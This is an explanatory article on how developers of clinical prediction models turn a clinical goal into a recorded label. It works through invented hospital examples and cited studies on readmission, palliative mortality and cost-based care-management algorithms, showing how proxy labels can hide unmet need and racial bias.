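# Choosing proxy targets and labels in predictive models of clinical outcomes

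## From a clinical goal to a recorded label

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a certain condition now or will develop it within some period. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention a regression formula for the risk that surgery for an obstructing colon cancer will leave a patient with a permanent stoma. They also mention a deep-learning model that estimates, from a heart tracing with a normal rhythm, whether the patient has atrial fibrillation. Clinicians use such probabilities to decide whether to operate, test, refer or call someone in.

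To build a model, developers need data on past patients whose outcomes were recorded. Clinicians want to know things such as how much help a patient needs or whether a treatment would benefit her, but databases seldom record these. Developers therefore train the model to predict something that is recorded, such as bills, diagnosis codes, admissions or deaths.

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, give working definitions of the terms involved. The target is what a system is claimed to predict, such as need, severity or benefit. A proxy is a measurable variable that developers use in place of something harder to observe. The label is the recorded value used to train or test the system, and it reflects the clinical testing, coding and paperwork that produced it. The clinical goal underlying all three is what care is meant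 to achieve for the patient.

### Training on past records

Training starts from a table with one row for each past patient. Most columns hold features, which are facts available at the moment of prediction, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results and earlier admissions. Another column holds the label, usually 1 if the outcome occurred afterwards and 0 if it did not. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on rows held back from training or, better, on patients from another hospital or a later period. In use, the model produces a score for a new patient whose outcome is not yet known.

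A model is fitted to predict the recorded label, not the clinical target it stands for. If the label reflects partly illness and partly a billing office's habits, the model will reproduce both. It therefore matters who recorded the labels and why.

Most of the data come from electronic health records, which hold what clinicians enter during care, and insurance claims, which providers send to insurers to get paid. *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that want to use such data in drug studies, describes the weaknesses of both. A claim may misstate or omit a disease, and its contents can change while the insurer and provider settle the bill. Health records are also used for billing and quality audits, and their contents depend on local routines, each clinician's habits and how the hospital set up its software. Both kinds of record are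 created only when a patient has contact with the health system.

Missing data are ambiguous too. A missing laboratory result may mean that nobody ordered the test, the laboratory never ran it, the result never reached the database, or someone lost it while preparing the data. Similarly, a missing diagnosis code can mean that the patient didn't have the disease or that nobody recorded it. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* that providers use diagnosis codes for billing and have incentives to report some outcomes too often and others too rarely.

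The FDA asks researchers to write two definitions for every important variable. The conceptual definition describes the condition according to current medical thinking. The operational definition is the rule for identifying it in the data, often a list of codes. Developers of prediction models also need both definitions, although many write down only the operational one.

### One chain, from goal to action

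A hypothetical hospital wants to find patients who need more help at home after discharge. Its clinical goal is for discharged patients to live safely at home, which includes being able to wash, dress and eat. One possible target is whether a patient will go without needed help with these daily activities in the 30 days after discharge if the hospital arranges only its usual service.

Researchers can measure something close to this by asking people. *RISKS AND HEALTH OUTCOMES OF NEW ONSET OF UNMET NEEDS FOR HELP* (Sands, Khan and Du, 2023) reports, from yearly interviews with older Americans, that 20% of those living in the community who have difficulty with mobility or self-care lack help they need with at least one activity. The invented hospital never interviewed its past patients, so it needs a proxy.

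Receiving home care, the obvious candidate for a label, can differ considerably from needing it. *Variation in stroke survivors' long-term home care use*, a study from South London, found that three months after their stroke, 12% of survivors who needed help with daily activities received no home care, while 24% of those who didn't need such help received it. Of the 1,774 survivors receiving home care, 439 (about a quarter) needed no help with those activities, though some may have needed help with other things, such as shopping. The choice of record also matters, because if only social care is counted, the share of survivors in need who received none rises from 12% to 51%.

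Payment data would also miss some of the help patients receive. In *Trends in Receipt of Help at Home After Hospital Discharge*, Bressman, Coe and colleagues (2021) found that more older Americans received help at home after a hospital stay in 2017 than in 2011, and that part of the increase came from sources not paid for by Medicare, the public insurer for older people. A label built from Medicare's payments for home care would record no help for a patient whose daughter moved in to care for them.

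So the hospital considers readmission instead. There is a reasonable case for it, since *Supporting at-risk older adults transitioning from hospital to home* cites evidence that people with unmet needs from new difficulties in daily activities are more likely to return to hospital or the emergency department. The same article reports that good discharge planning could prevent between 27% and 76% of readmissions. Even at the top of that range, better planning would not prevent about a quarter of them.

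Suppose the hospital accepts this. Its proxy is readmission within 30 days, and its label is an admission within that period that appears in its own database. The model's score is the estimated probability of that label. The action is a phone call to every patient whose score passes a threshold, made by a discharge nurse who can arrange home visits. The hospital could have chosen differently at each step, and some developers would have used the cost of care as their proxy for need.

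Data scientists call this work problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines it as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task, which includes deciding what to predict, from which inputs, and for whom. The idea predates the current wave of machine learning. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) trace it through the statistician David Hand, who called the step from a client's problem to a statistical question one of the hardest in statistics, and through the field of knowledge discovery in databases. Researchers dissatisfied with the lack of applied work in artificial intelligence founded that field, holding workshops from 1989 and yearly conferences from 1995. Its most widely adopted step-by-step guide to data mining, CRISP-DM, starts with converting a business aim into a data mining problem but gives very little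 instruction on how to do it.

Passi and Barocas also watched a team try to turn a goal into a label. A company that sold car dealers the details of would-be buyers with poor credit wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team equated quality with whether a dealer could finance the buyer. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, and finally to whether a score was above 500. The models could barely separate people near that line, and the company halted the project. Each substitution had been sensible enough, but by the end the team was judging its work against the last one. A business analyst later explained the failure by the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, without addressing what makes a good lead.

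### AUROC, calibration and the threshold

The table below shows eight patients from the invented hospital. The last column comes from phone interviews that the hospital would not normally carry out.

| Patient | Score | Readmission in the hospital's database (label) | Went without needed help (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes | No |
| B | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 50% | No | No |
| D | 40% | Yes | No |
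| E | 30% | No | Yes |
| F | 15% | No | Yes |
| G | 10% | No | No |
| H | 5% | No | No |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is the share of pairs, each with one patient from each group, in which the patient with the outcome has the higher score. Three readmitted patients and five others make 15 pairs. The readmitted patient scores higher in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC for the label is 14/15, or 0.93. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

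Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of the outcome. The eight scores add up to 3.0 expected readmissions, and the database records three. Van Calster and colleagues call this agreement mean calibration, the loosest of four levels. A stricter check would test whether about one in five patients with scores near 20% were readmitted, but eight patients are far too few for that.

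The threshold determines which scores lead to action, and its proper value depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the hospital acts at a probability of *t* or above, it accepts up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms for each patient correctly flagged. A threshold of one in three means accepting up to two unneeded phone calls for each useful one. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, surgeons use a model's estimate of the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to choose between more and less extensive surgery. The usual threshold of 10% implies accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. The model clearly did not determine the right threshold, since clinicians from different countries proposed values from 5% to 40%.

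A model can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another. Dividing every score in the table by 100 lowers patient A's predicted risk to 0.8%. The order of the patients and the AUROC of 0.93 stay the same, but the nurse now phones nobody. Van Calster and colleagues give the same example with the tumour model, where dividing by 100 would steer women at very high risk of cancer away from the surgery they need. They argue that no AUROC, however high, is enough to make a model useful, and that even good ranking and calibration together do not show that clinicians should use it.

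### Two faults, and why accuracy hides both

With the threshold at one in three, the nurse phones A, B, C and D. Only B was going without help, but the result looks excellent when measured against the label, because she reaches all three patients who were readmitted and makes one unnecessary call.

In this invented example, A and D returned to hospital with a chest infection and a bleeding wound, although both had family at home who looked after them well. F could not wash or cook alone and had nobody to help, but never went back to any hospital. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, call this a construct gap, meaning that the label measures something different from the target. Here the label is readmission and the target is lack of help, so even perfect records of every readmission would not change the labels for A, D and F.

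E fell at home and another hospital across town admitted her. Her label would be wrong even if the target were readmission itself, because the database was supposed to record readmissions and missed hers. *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes* points out that a health system's own records omit admissions outside its network unless the hospitals exchange data, while insurance claims include them. Diagnoses can also go missing. *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach*, a Swiss study, explains that hospitals there need to code only diseases that affect the inpatient treatment, so a correctly coded stay can omit a real condition that outpatient doctors manage.

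Li and colleagues use the term label measurement bias when errors of this sort vary between groups. Their example is the pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that estimates oxygen in the blood. Low oxygen that the device failed to detect was roughly three times as common in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on its readings would have the right quantity as its label and the wrong values for some patients more than others. In their notation, with *Y\** for the target, *Ỹ* for the label and *G* for the group, label bias exists when

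P(*Y\** = *Ỹ* | *G* = *g*₀) ≠ P(*Y\** = *Ỹ* | *G* ≠ *g*₀),

that is, when the label matches the target more often in one group than in the others. This is a narrow definition. A label that is wrong equally often in every group would pass, and the nurse would still phone the wrong people.

The two problems need different fixes. Adding insurance claims would correct E's label but would not reduce the construct gap, which calls for another proxy or for asking patients directly.

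The usual tests catch neither fault, because the hospital can run them only against the label, where the model's AUROC is 0.93. Scored against the last column of the table, which the hospital does not have, the same model ranks the patient in need higher in only 8 of 15 pairs. That is an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Mean calibration still looks perfect against that column, because three patients went without help and the scores add up to three.

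Testing on held-back patients does not solve this problem, because their labels come from the same database and follow the same rule. Passi and Barocas observe that when training and test data share labelling errors, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, explain why by splitting the work into two models. A measurement model estimates the target from recorded data, and a prediction model predicts that estimate from the patient's features. Developers can test the prediction model on held-back data, but they cannot test the measurement model this way because nobody observed the target. A team that simply adopts readmission as its label has still chosen a measurement model, one that assumes need and recorded readmission are the same thing.

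Li and colleagues found, in simulations and on real data, that collecting more labels can make bias worse when the labels themselves are biased.

Practitioners nevertheless tend to set firmer standards for predictive performance than for validity, meaning whether the variable they predict measures the right thing. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, seven of them in health care, about how they choose what to predict. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. Their standards for validity were more flexible, and depended on the stakes and on how much work a better measure would take. The researchers think this is probably because performance, unlike validity, can be reduced to one number. That explanation is plausible, but we can't estimate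 how common the practice is from 15 people in the researchers' own professional networks.

### Five sources of target variable bias

The 2023 framework by Guerdan and colleagues helps identify where a label might fail. They use "target variable bias" for the systematic differences between the outcome that experts care about and its stand-in in the data, and they name five sources. One of these, outcome measurement error, can affect any prediction task. The other four arise only when the decision can change the outcome, as a home visit can.

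- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the target and the proxy. It covers both faults in the table, and it enters when the team picks a label.
- Intervention effects arise because earlier decisions changed the outcomes now on record. A frail patient may have stayed out of hospital because a nurse visited her every day, and a model that leaves out the visits will treat patients like her as low risk.
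- Selective labels are outcomes that exist only under the decision somebody actually took. Nobody observes how a patient sent home without visits would have done with them.
- Selection bias occurs when patients' characteristics influenced those earlier decisions, so that the outcome data over-represent some groups and under-represent others. If nurses arranged visits mainly for people living alone, the hospital has few records of such people managing without.
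- Confounding occurs when something absent from the data affected both the decision and the outcome, such as how unsteady a patient looked on her feet. Standard methods of causal inference then cannot fully correct for the effects of past treatment or for selective labels.

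## Stating the decision the prediction is meant to inform

Before choosing a label, the people who will use a model should write down the decision it will inform. The statement names who acts, on which patients, at what prediction time, with what action and over what horizon, and it sets out what would count as success. The invented hospital that phones patients after discharge might write this:

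| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts | One discharge nurse, who has time for ten calls a day |
| Patients | Adults going home from the medical wards, but not those going to a nursing home |
| Prediction time | 8 a.m. on the day of discharge, using only what the record holds by then |
| Action | A phone call within two days, and home visits if the patient lacks help |
| Horizon | 30 days from discharge |
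| Success | Fewer patients go without needed help with washing, dressing or eating than among similar patients who get only the usual service |

These entries rule out some design choices. If the hospital's coders assign final billing codes after a patient has left, a model that relies on those codes may do very well on old records, but the codes will not be available at 8 a.m. on discharge day. The limit of ten calls a day roughly determines how many patients the threshold can select. The last entry concerns the target rather than the label, so the hospital could reduce readmissions and still fail by its own standard.

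The statement should also describe the hospital's resources. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, treat an institution's staff, routines and constraints as part of the prediction problem. On their account, a task like "predict heart disease" means predicting it in a place with certain protocols for tests and drugs and a certain mix of patients. They also want institutions to compare a model with the alternatives, including no model. The invented hospital, for example, might do better without a model if it hired a second nurse and phoned everyone.

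*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers must state the treatment conditions under which a prediction holds. "Only the usual service" in the last row partly does this, but a real hospital would have to specify what that service includes.

### How the decision sets the horizon

The prediction horizon should follow from how long the action takes to benefit the patient. Replacing a worn hip or knee is painful and recovery takes months, so the operation makes sense only for someone who will live long enough to benefit. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) used Medicare claims from before each operation to predict death between one and 12 months afterwards. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused them, though a surgeon worried about complications would want to predict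 those deaths. They stopped at 12 months because earlier studies had found substantial disability six months after surgery but better results at a year.

About 4% of the patients died within that window, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The researchers then simulated reassigning that tenth's operations to eligible patients at medium risk. Across Medicare, this would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, or between three and four postponements for each futile operation avoided. Whether that trade is worth making can't be determined by a model, which is a reason to define success before anyone sees the results.

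### Risk, need and benefit

Risk is the probability that a patient will have the outcome under usual care. Need is a problem that help could relieve, however likely the outcome is. Benefit is the difference a particular action would make to the patient.

In the earlier table of eight invented patients, patient A had the highest risk but no unmet need, while patient F had a low risk and an unmet need. A patient with an unmet need may also not benefit from the intervention. For example, home visits won't meet the need of a patient who cannot dress alone but refuses to have strangers in the house.

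Liu and colleagues use the standard notation of causal inference, in which *Y*(0) is the outcome a patient would have without the action and *Y*(1) the outcome with it. For a bad outcome such as an admission, and a patient with recorded features *X*,

risk = P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*)

benefit = P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*) − P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*).

Benefit is much harder to learn than risk because nobody ever observes the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. The formulas for risk and benefit don't include need, so a hospital that cares about need has to measure it separately or find a proxy.

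Some decisions require only a prediction of the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two people thinking about rain. One, in a drought, is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance and must know whether dancing causes rain. The other is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and only has to know how likely rain is, since umbrellas don't affect the weather. If *π* is the payoff, *X*₀ the action and *Y* the outcome, the value of doing a little more of the action is

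d*π*/d*X*₀ = ∂*π*/∂*X*₀ + (∂*π*/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*₀).

The first term is the action's value given the outcome, and calculating it requires a prediction of *Y*. The second is the action's value from changing the outcome, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first is zero for the rain dance. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like whether to take an umbrella prediction policy problems, and they count joint replacement among them.

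Even there, the researchers had to make an assumption about benefit. The patients most likely to die might also have been in the most pain and had the most to gain from surgery while they lived. The researchers checked visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections, and found that none varied significantly with predicted mortality. They also assumed that the payoff function was known, which is not true in much of medicine.

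A programme to prevent admissions is meant to change the outcome that the model predicts. Whom to enrol therefore depends mostly on how much the programme would lower each patient's risk, which the prediction alone can't show.

### An invented programme with 100 places

Suppose a programme to prevent hospital admissions has 100 places and 200 candidates, who fall into two equal groups. All the numbers are invented.

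| | Risk of admission without the programme | Risk with it | Admissions prevented if this group gets all 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 patients) | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Group B (100 patients) | 20% | 12% | 8 |

A model that predicts the risk of admission perfectly ranks everyone in group A above everyone in group B. The programme therefore enrols group A and prevents two admissions, whereas ranking people by how much they would benefit from the programme would prevent eight.

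A lottery would also have done better than the model. It would have given about 50 places to each group and prevented five admissions on average, one in A and four in B. A better algorithm or more data would not help, because the model already predicts admission perfectly.

### When do the highest-risk patients gain most?

Most risk targeting assumes that the patients at highest risk benefit most from a programme. If a patient's risk is *p* and the programme cuts it by a fraction *r*, the benefit is *r* × *p*. If *r* is the same for everyone, ranking patients by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit.

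*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, which studies hospital readmission, explicitly makes this assumption. In its simulation, a provider who sees a patient who would otherwise be readmitted has a 10% chance of preventing the readmission, whoever the patient is. At that rate, the invented programme would prevent four admissions in group A and two in group B, so ranking by risk would be right.

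The fraction *r* doesn't have to be the same for everyone. Group A starts with twice the risk of group B, so it gains more as long as its *r* is more than half of B's. In the table, *r* is 5% for A and 40% for B, so B gains more. Risk also limits benefit, since a programme cannot lower a 1% risk by more than one percentage point. A risk score is therefore a reasonable way to exclude people with almost nothing to gain, even where it ranks the rest poorly.

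The assumption fails when the programme cannot change what makes patients high-risk. Readmission is a likely example. *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* (Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual measures of unplanned readmission do not separate those a hospital could have prevented from those it couldn't. Attempts to identify preventable readmissions from coded data have missed many of them. If the patients with the highest scores keep returning because their disease is advancing, *r* is smallest where *p* is largest.

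Patients at high risk of an outcome may not benefit from an intervention meant to prevent it. *Health Care Hotspotting* reports a randomised trial of a support programme after discharge for patients with very high use of health care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients offered the programme returned to hospital, against 61.7% of those who received usual care. These patients were at high risk, yet the offer made no detectable difference on average. The confidence interval, from about 6 points fewer readmissions to nearly 8 points more, leaves room for a modest effect. Admissions in the enrolled group fell by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrolment to the six months after, so the programme would have seemed very effective without a control group. But admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group, since people selected when they are at their worst tend to improve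 anyway.

The average may hide patients whom the programme helped. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed data from 782 participants and linked greater participation to fewer readmissions. Several of them work for the Camden Coalition, which ran the programme. The trial also randomised who was offered the programme, not who took part, so whatever made some patients willing to take part may explain some of the difference in readmissions. But if the finding holds, willingness to take part would be a better guide to benefit than past admissions.

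Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether people at higher risk benefit more from treatment. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials of capital grants for very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, and acupuncture for chronic headache. For each trial, they trained a model on the control group to predict how people would fare untreated, then estimated how the treatment effect varied with that baseline risk. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more, but in the job training trial the estimated effect was about the same at all levels of risk. The estimates were so noisy that there was very little statistically significant evidence in any trial that people at higher risk gained more.

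In principle, this is a reason to predict benefit directly. But when Sharma and Wilder built models of benefit from the features recorded in five trials, ranking people by predicted benefit clearly beat ranking them by risk in only one, a trial of class sizes. They then simulated a much better model by letting it use information from people's actual outcomes, and ranking by benefit did better in all five trials. No hospital could use outcomes that have not happened yet, so this second result is best read as an upper bound on what better data might achieve.

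Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, is more optimistic. He describes the causal forest, which builds thousands of decision trees to group patients by how much a treatment changed their outcomes, rather than by the outcomes themselves, as an ordinary forest does. He and his colleagues applied it to a large trial of intensive blood pressure control. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more lowered cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points on average. Among patients the forest predicted would benefit, the reduction was 9.36 points. Advocates of the method produced this result by reanalysing a single trial, and selecting patients with favourable estimates tends to include some whose estimates are favourable by chance, so the size of the gap needs confirming in a new trial.

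Inoue's other example, which may be more useful to someone choosing a target, is an experiment in Oregon that gave low-income people public health insurance. Those whose blood pressure improved most had previously spent little or nothing on health care. The reverse was true for depression, which improved most in older people with extensive health problems. So the same programme can most benefit the sickest people on one outcome and people who had barely used health care on another. Evidence that the highest-risk patients benefit most from one action on one outcome doesn't automatically apply to other actions or outcomes.

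There is also a moral argument for ranking by risk, since some people think the worst off should come first even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reason but want institutions to state it openly. Sharma and Wilder roughly estimate how strong this preference would have to be. Where ranking by benefit worked at all, ranking by risk was usually better only if a policymaker valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as highly as the same gain to someone at the 25th.

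Few hospitals have trial data on their own programmes, and confounding can distort estimates made from records of past care, so predicting risk will often be the only practical option. In that case, the decision statement should also give a reason to think that high-risk patients will respond to the action. A high risk under current care is not such a reason, as van Geloven and colleagues explain, because it does not show what would happen under a different treatment. If nobody can supply a reason, the hospital could randomise some of the places in the programme to find out whether these patients respond.

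### Death within a year as a label for palliative need

Palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress in people with serious illness, often starts late or never. *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that 7 to 8% of US hospital admissions need it and that fewer than half of those receive it. Doctors are short of time and tend to overestimate how long patients will live. Palliative teams have too few staff to read every chart.

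Avati and colleagues at Stanford found it hard to state explicit criteria for who would benefit, so they predicted death and said it was a proxy. Their paper contains nearly a full decision statement. The palliative care team contacts newly admitted patients without waiting for a referral. The prediction time is the second day of the admission, because the first day's tests and diagnoses are usually in the record by then. The horizon is three to 12 months, because less than three months leaves too little time to arrange palliative care, while beyond 12 months prediction gets difficult and a scarce service has more urgent patients to see. To measure success, they planned to count palliative consultations and documented conversations about patients' goals. These counts measure activity and could rise without any patient being in less pain.

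The model was a neural network with 18 hidden layers. Its inputs were mainly counts of diagnosis, procedure, prescription and encounter codes from the year before the prediction date. Its AUROC was 0.93 on held-out patients overall and 0.87 on those in hospital, the group the team meant to contact. With the threshold set so that nine in ten flagged patients died within the window, the model identified 34% of deaths overall and 32% of those among hospital patients. About one in ten hospital patients died within the window, so out of 1,000 such patients, the model would flag about 37 to the team, of whom 34 would die within the window, and would miss another 71 who would die.

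Those figures depend on how the researchers picked prediction dates, which they did by working backwards from known outcomes. For a patient who had died, they took the earliest suitable contact between three and 12 months before death, and for a survivor the latest suitable contact with at least a year of later records. Everyone also needed a year of earlier records. Of 131,009 patients with a recorded death, 15,713 met the conditions. A hospital team cannot pick dates this way because it does not know who will die or when. It would also see patients who will die within weeks and patients who are new to the hospital. The test included neither group, so its results may not hold on a real ward.

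*Design of one-year mortality forecast at hospital admission based* (2019) describes later models that use the same label as the Stanford network but are simpler. They were meant to help staff decide at admission whom to include in a palliative care programme. The paper gives likely death within 12 months as the main clinical indicator for inclusion. The label therefore matches an existing entry rule, which makes it easy to defend to clinicians, but that rule is itself a proxy for need. These models are now outdated as software, but a newer model trained on the same label would have the same gap between label and need.

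There is still a good case for using death as the label, because it is recorded far better than pain or loneliness and has a date. Avati and colleagues also required that apparent survivors had been in contact with the hospital at least a year later, so an unrecorded death was unlikely to be counted as survival. The decision also depends more on predicting death than on preventing it. Clinicians don't offer palliative care chiefly to change whether the patient dies, although the 2019 paper cites one study in which patients who received it early lived longer. The risk is also low, since a careful talk about end-of-life wishes does much less harm to a patient who then lives five more years than wrongly denying someone a new hip. The talk can still upset people, and it takes time that a short-staffed team could give to someone else.

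The Stanford palliative team also read the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients from the highest-scoring group and judged all 50 suitable for referral, including any who had lived longer than a year. Avati and colleagues took this as a sign that death was a reasonable proxy, but it is evidence only that high scorers were suitable. Given the threshold, about 45 of the 50 would have died within the window, and few palliative doctors would turn such patients away. The paper reports no similar review of patients with low scores, whom the label is most likely to miss.

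A label based on time to death gives a 0 to someone with severe breathlessness from lung disease who may live for three years and need help with it every day. It gives a 1 to a healthy person who is killed in a road accident six months after a minor operation, though that person had no symptoms to treat. The label also leaves out patients' wishes. Avati and colleagues cite a finding that about 80% of Americans would like to spend their final days at home and only 20% do, but death records don't show whether a patient wanted this.

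Another label was available. Avati and colleagues describe an earlier scoring method by Meffert and colleagues, who asked the treating doctor at discharge whether each patient had palliative care needs and used the answers to build a score for use at admission. They collected answers for 39,849 patients, so the approach is feasible on a large scale. This label is closer to the target, but it depends on the judgment of treating doctors, whose optimism and lack of time were the reasons for building a model. Patients whose needs the doctors overlooked would again get a 0.

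Whether death within a year is a good label depends on the action it informs, and "palliative care" covers at least two. A conversation about end-of-life wishes is useful mainly because death may be near, so death within a year is a fairly good label for deciding whom to approach. Researchers have tried mortality predictions as prompts for such conversations in a randomised trial. Relief of pain or breathlessness is useful because the patient is suffering now, so a hospital would do better to start by asking patients about their symptoms.

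## Choosing among cost, use of care and measures of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to help decide whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were scoring roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

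The target was a patient's need for extra care in the coming year, and the label was the total cost of the patient's care in that year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

Obermeyer and colleagues had rare access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with the health records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital's programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It also sent information to the primary care doctors of patients above the 55th percentile and asked whether those patients would benefit.

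### Equal costs, unequal illness

The algorithm treated Black and White patients about equally when judged against its label, cost. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

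The reason is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. It spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients when the researchers compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when they compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Comparing average costs alone would have missed this gap, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had more active conditions (1.90 on average against 1.20). A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis.

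All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, jobs and childcare, as well as patients' distrust of doctors and bias among doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or White primary care provider. Those with a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care. The researchers cannot tell from their own data how much each cause contributed to the gap.

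To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on illness from the year the algorithm was predicting, and these data would not have been available when the prediction was made. The 46.5% therefore measures the disparity, and a model with a better label would not necessarily reach it.

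Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias differs from others in the literature and is harder to detect. An algorithm trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce an existing inequality and spread it wherever it is used. The cost algorithm's bias was hard to detect because its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups, so someone with only the claims data and the scores would have had little reason to look further.

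### One training method, three labels

To test how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital admissions) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For each model, the table shows what share of each outcome came from patients ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

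| Label used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained on. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly, since the largest difference in any outcome is 4.4 percentage points. The relative differences are larger. The model trained on chronic conditions captured about 27% less of the total cost than the model trained on total cost, which captured about 29% less of the chronic illness. The 27% loss would matter to a health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients.

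The share of Black patients in the top group changed much more, nearly doubling from 14.1% to 26.7%. Developers who looked only at overall accuracy could reasonably have chosen any of the three labels without knowing how much their choice would affect who got help.

Avoidable cost is a compromise between the other two targets. The model that predicted it captured 14% less of the total cost than the cost model and 12% less of the chronic illness than the conditions model, but it was the best of the three at finding patients headed for emergency care or admission. Avoidable cost also suits care-management programmes, which work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that lead to such care.

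### What doctors corrected

The programme did not enrol patients on the score alone, so doctors could have made up for the label's faults. It enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared that share with the shares that other ways of choosing the same number of patients would have produced.

| How patients were chosen | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
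|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions within each score band | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. They may not have corrected even that much, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic illness than a random draw from the same score bands. The doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that aren't in the data, and eligibility rules, such as those on nursing-home residence, also affected enrolment. But a developer shouldn't assume that clinicians will correct for a poor label.

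### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a sensible choice. Insurers record it for every claim, in a single unit, and it reflects how severe an illness is as long as patients get the care they need. One aim of these programmes is to save money, and patients with high future costs might offer the largest savings. Cost was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar models.

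If a programme's only goal were to save money, the gap between cost and illness would matter much less. Total cost would still be a doubtful label, because the target would be the savings the programme could achieve. A patient on dialysis, for example, costs a great deal every year, and a care manager may be unable to reduce that cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care-management programmes do not reduce every type of cost, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

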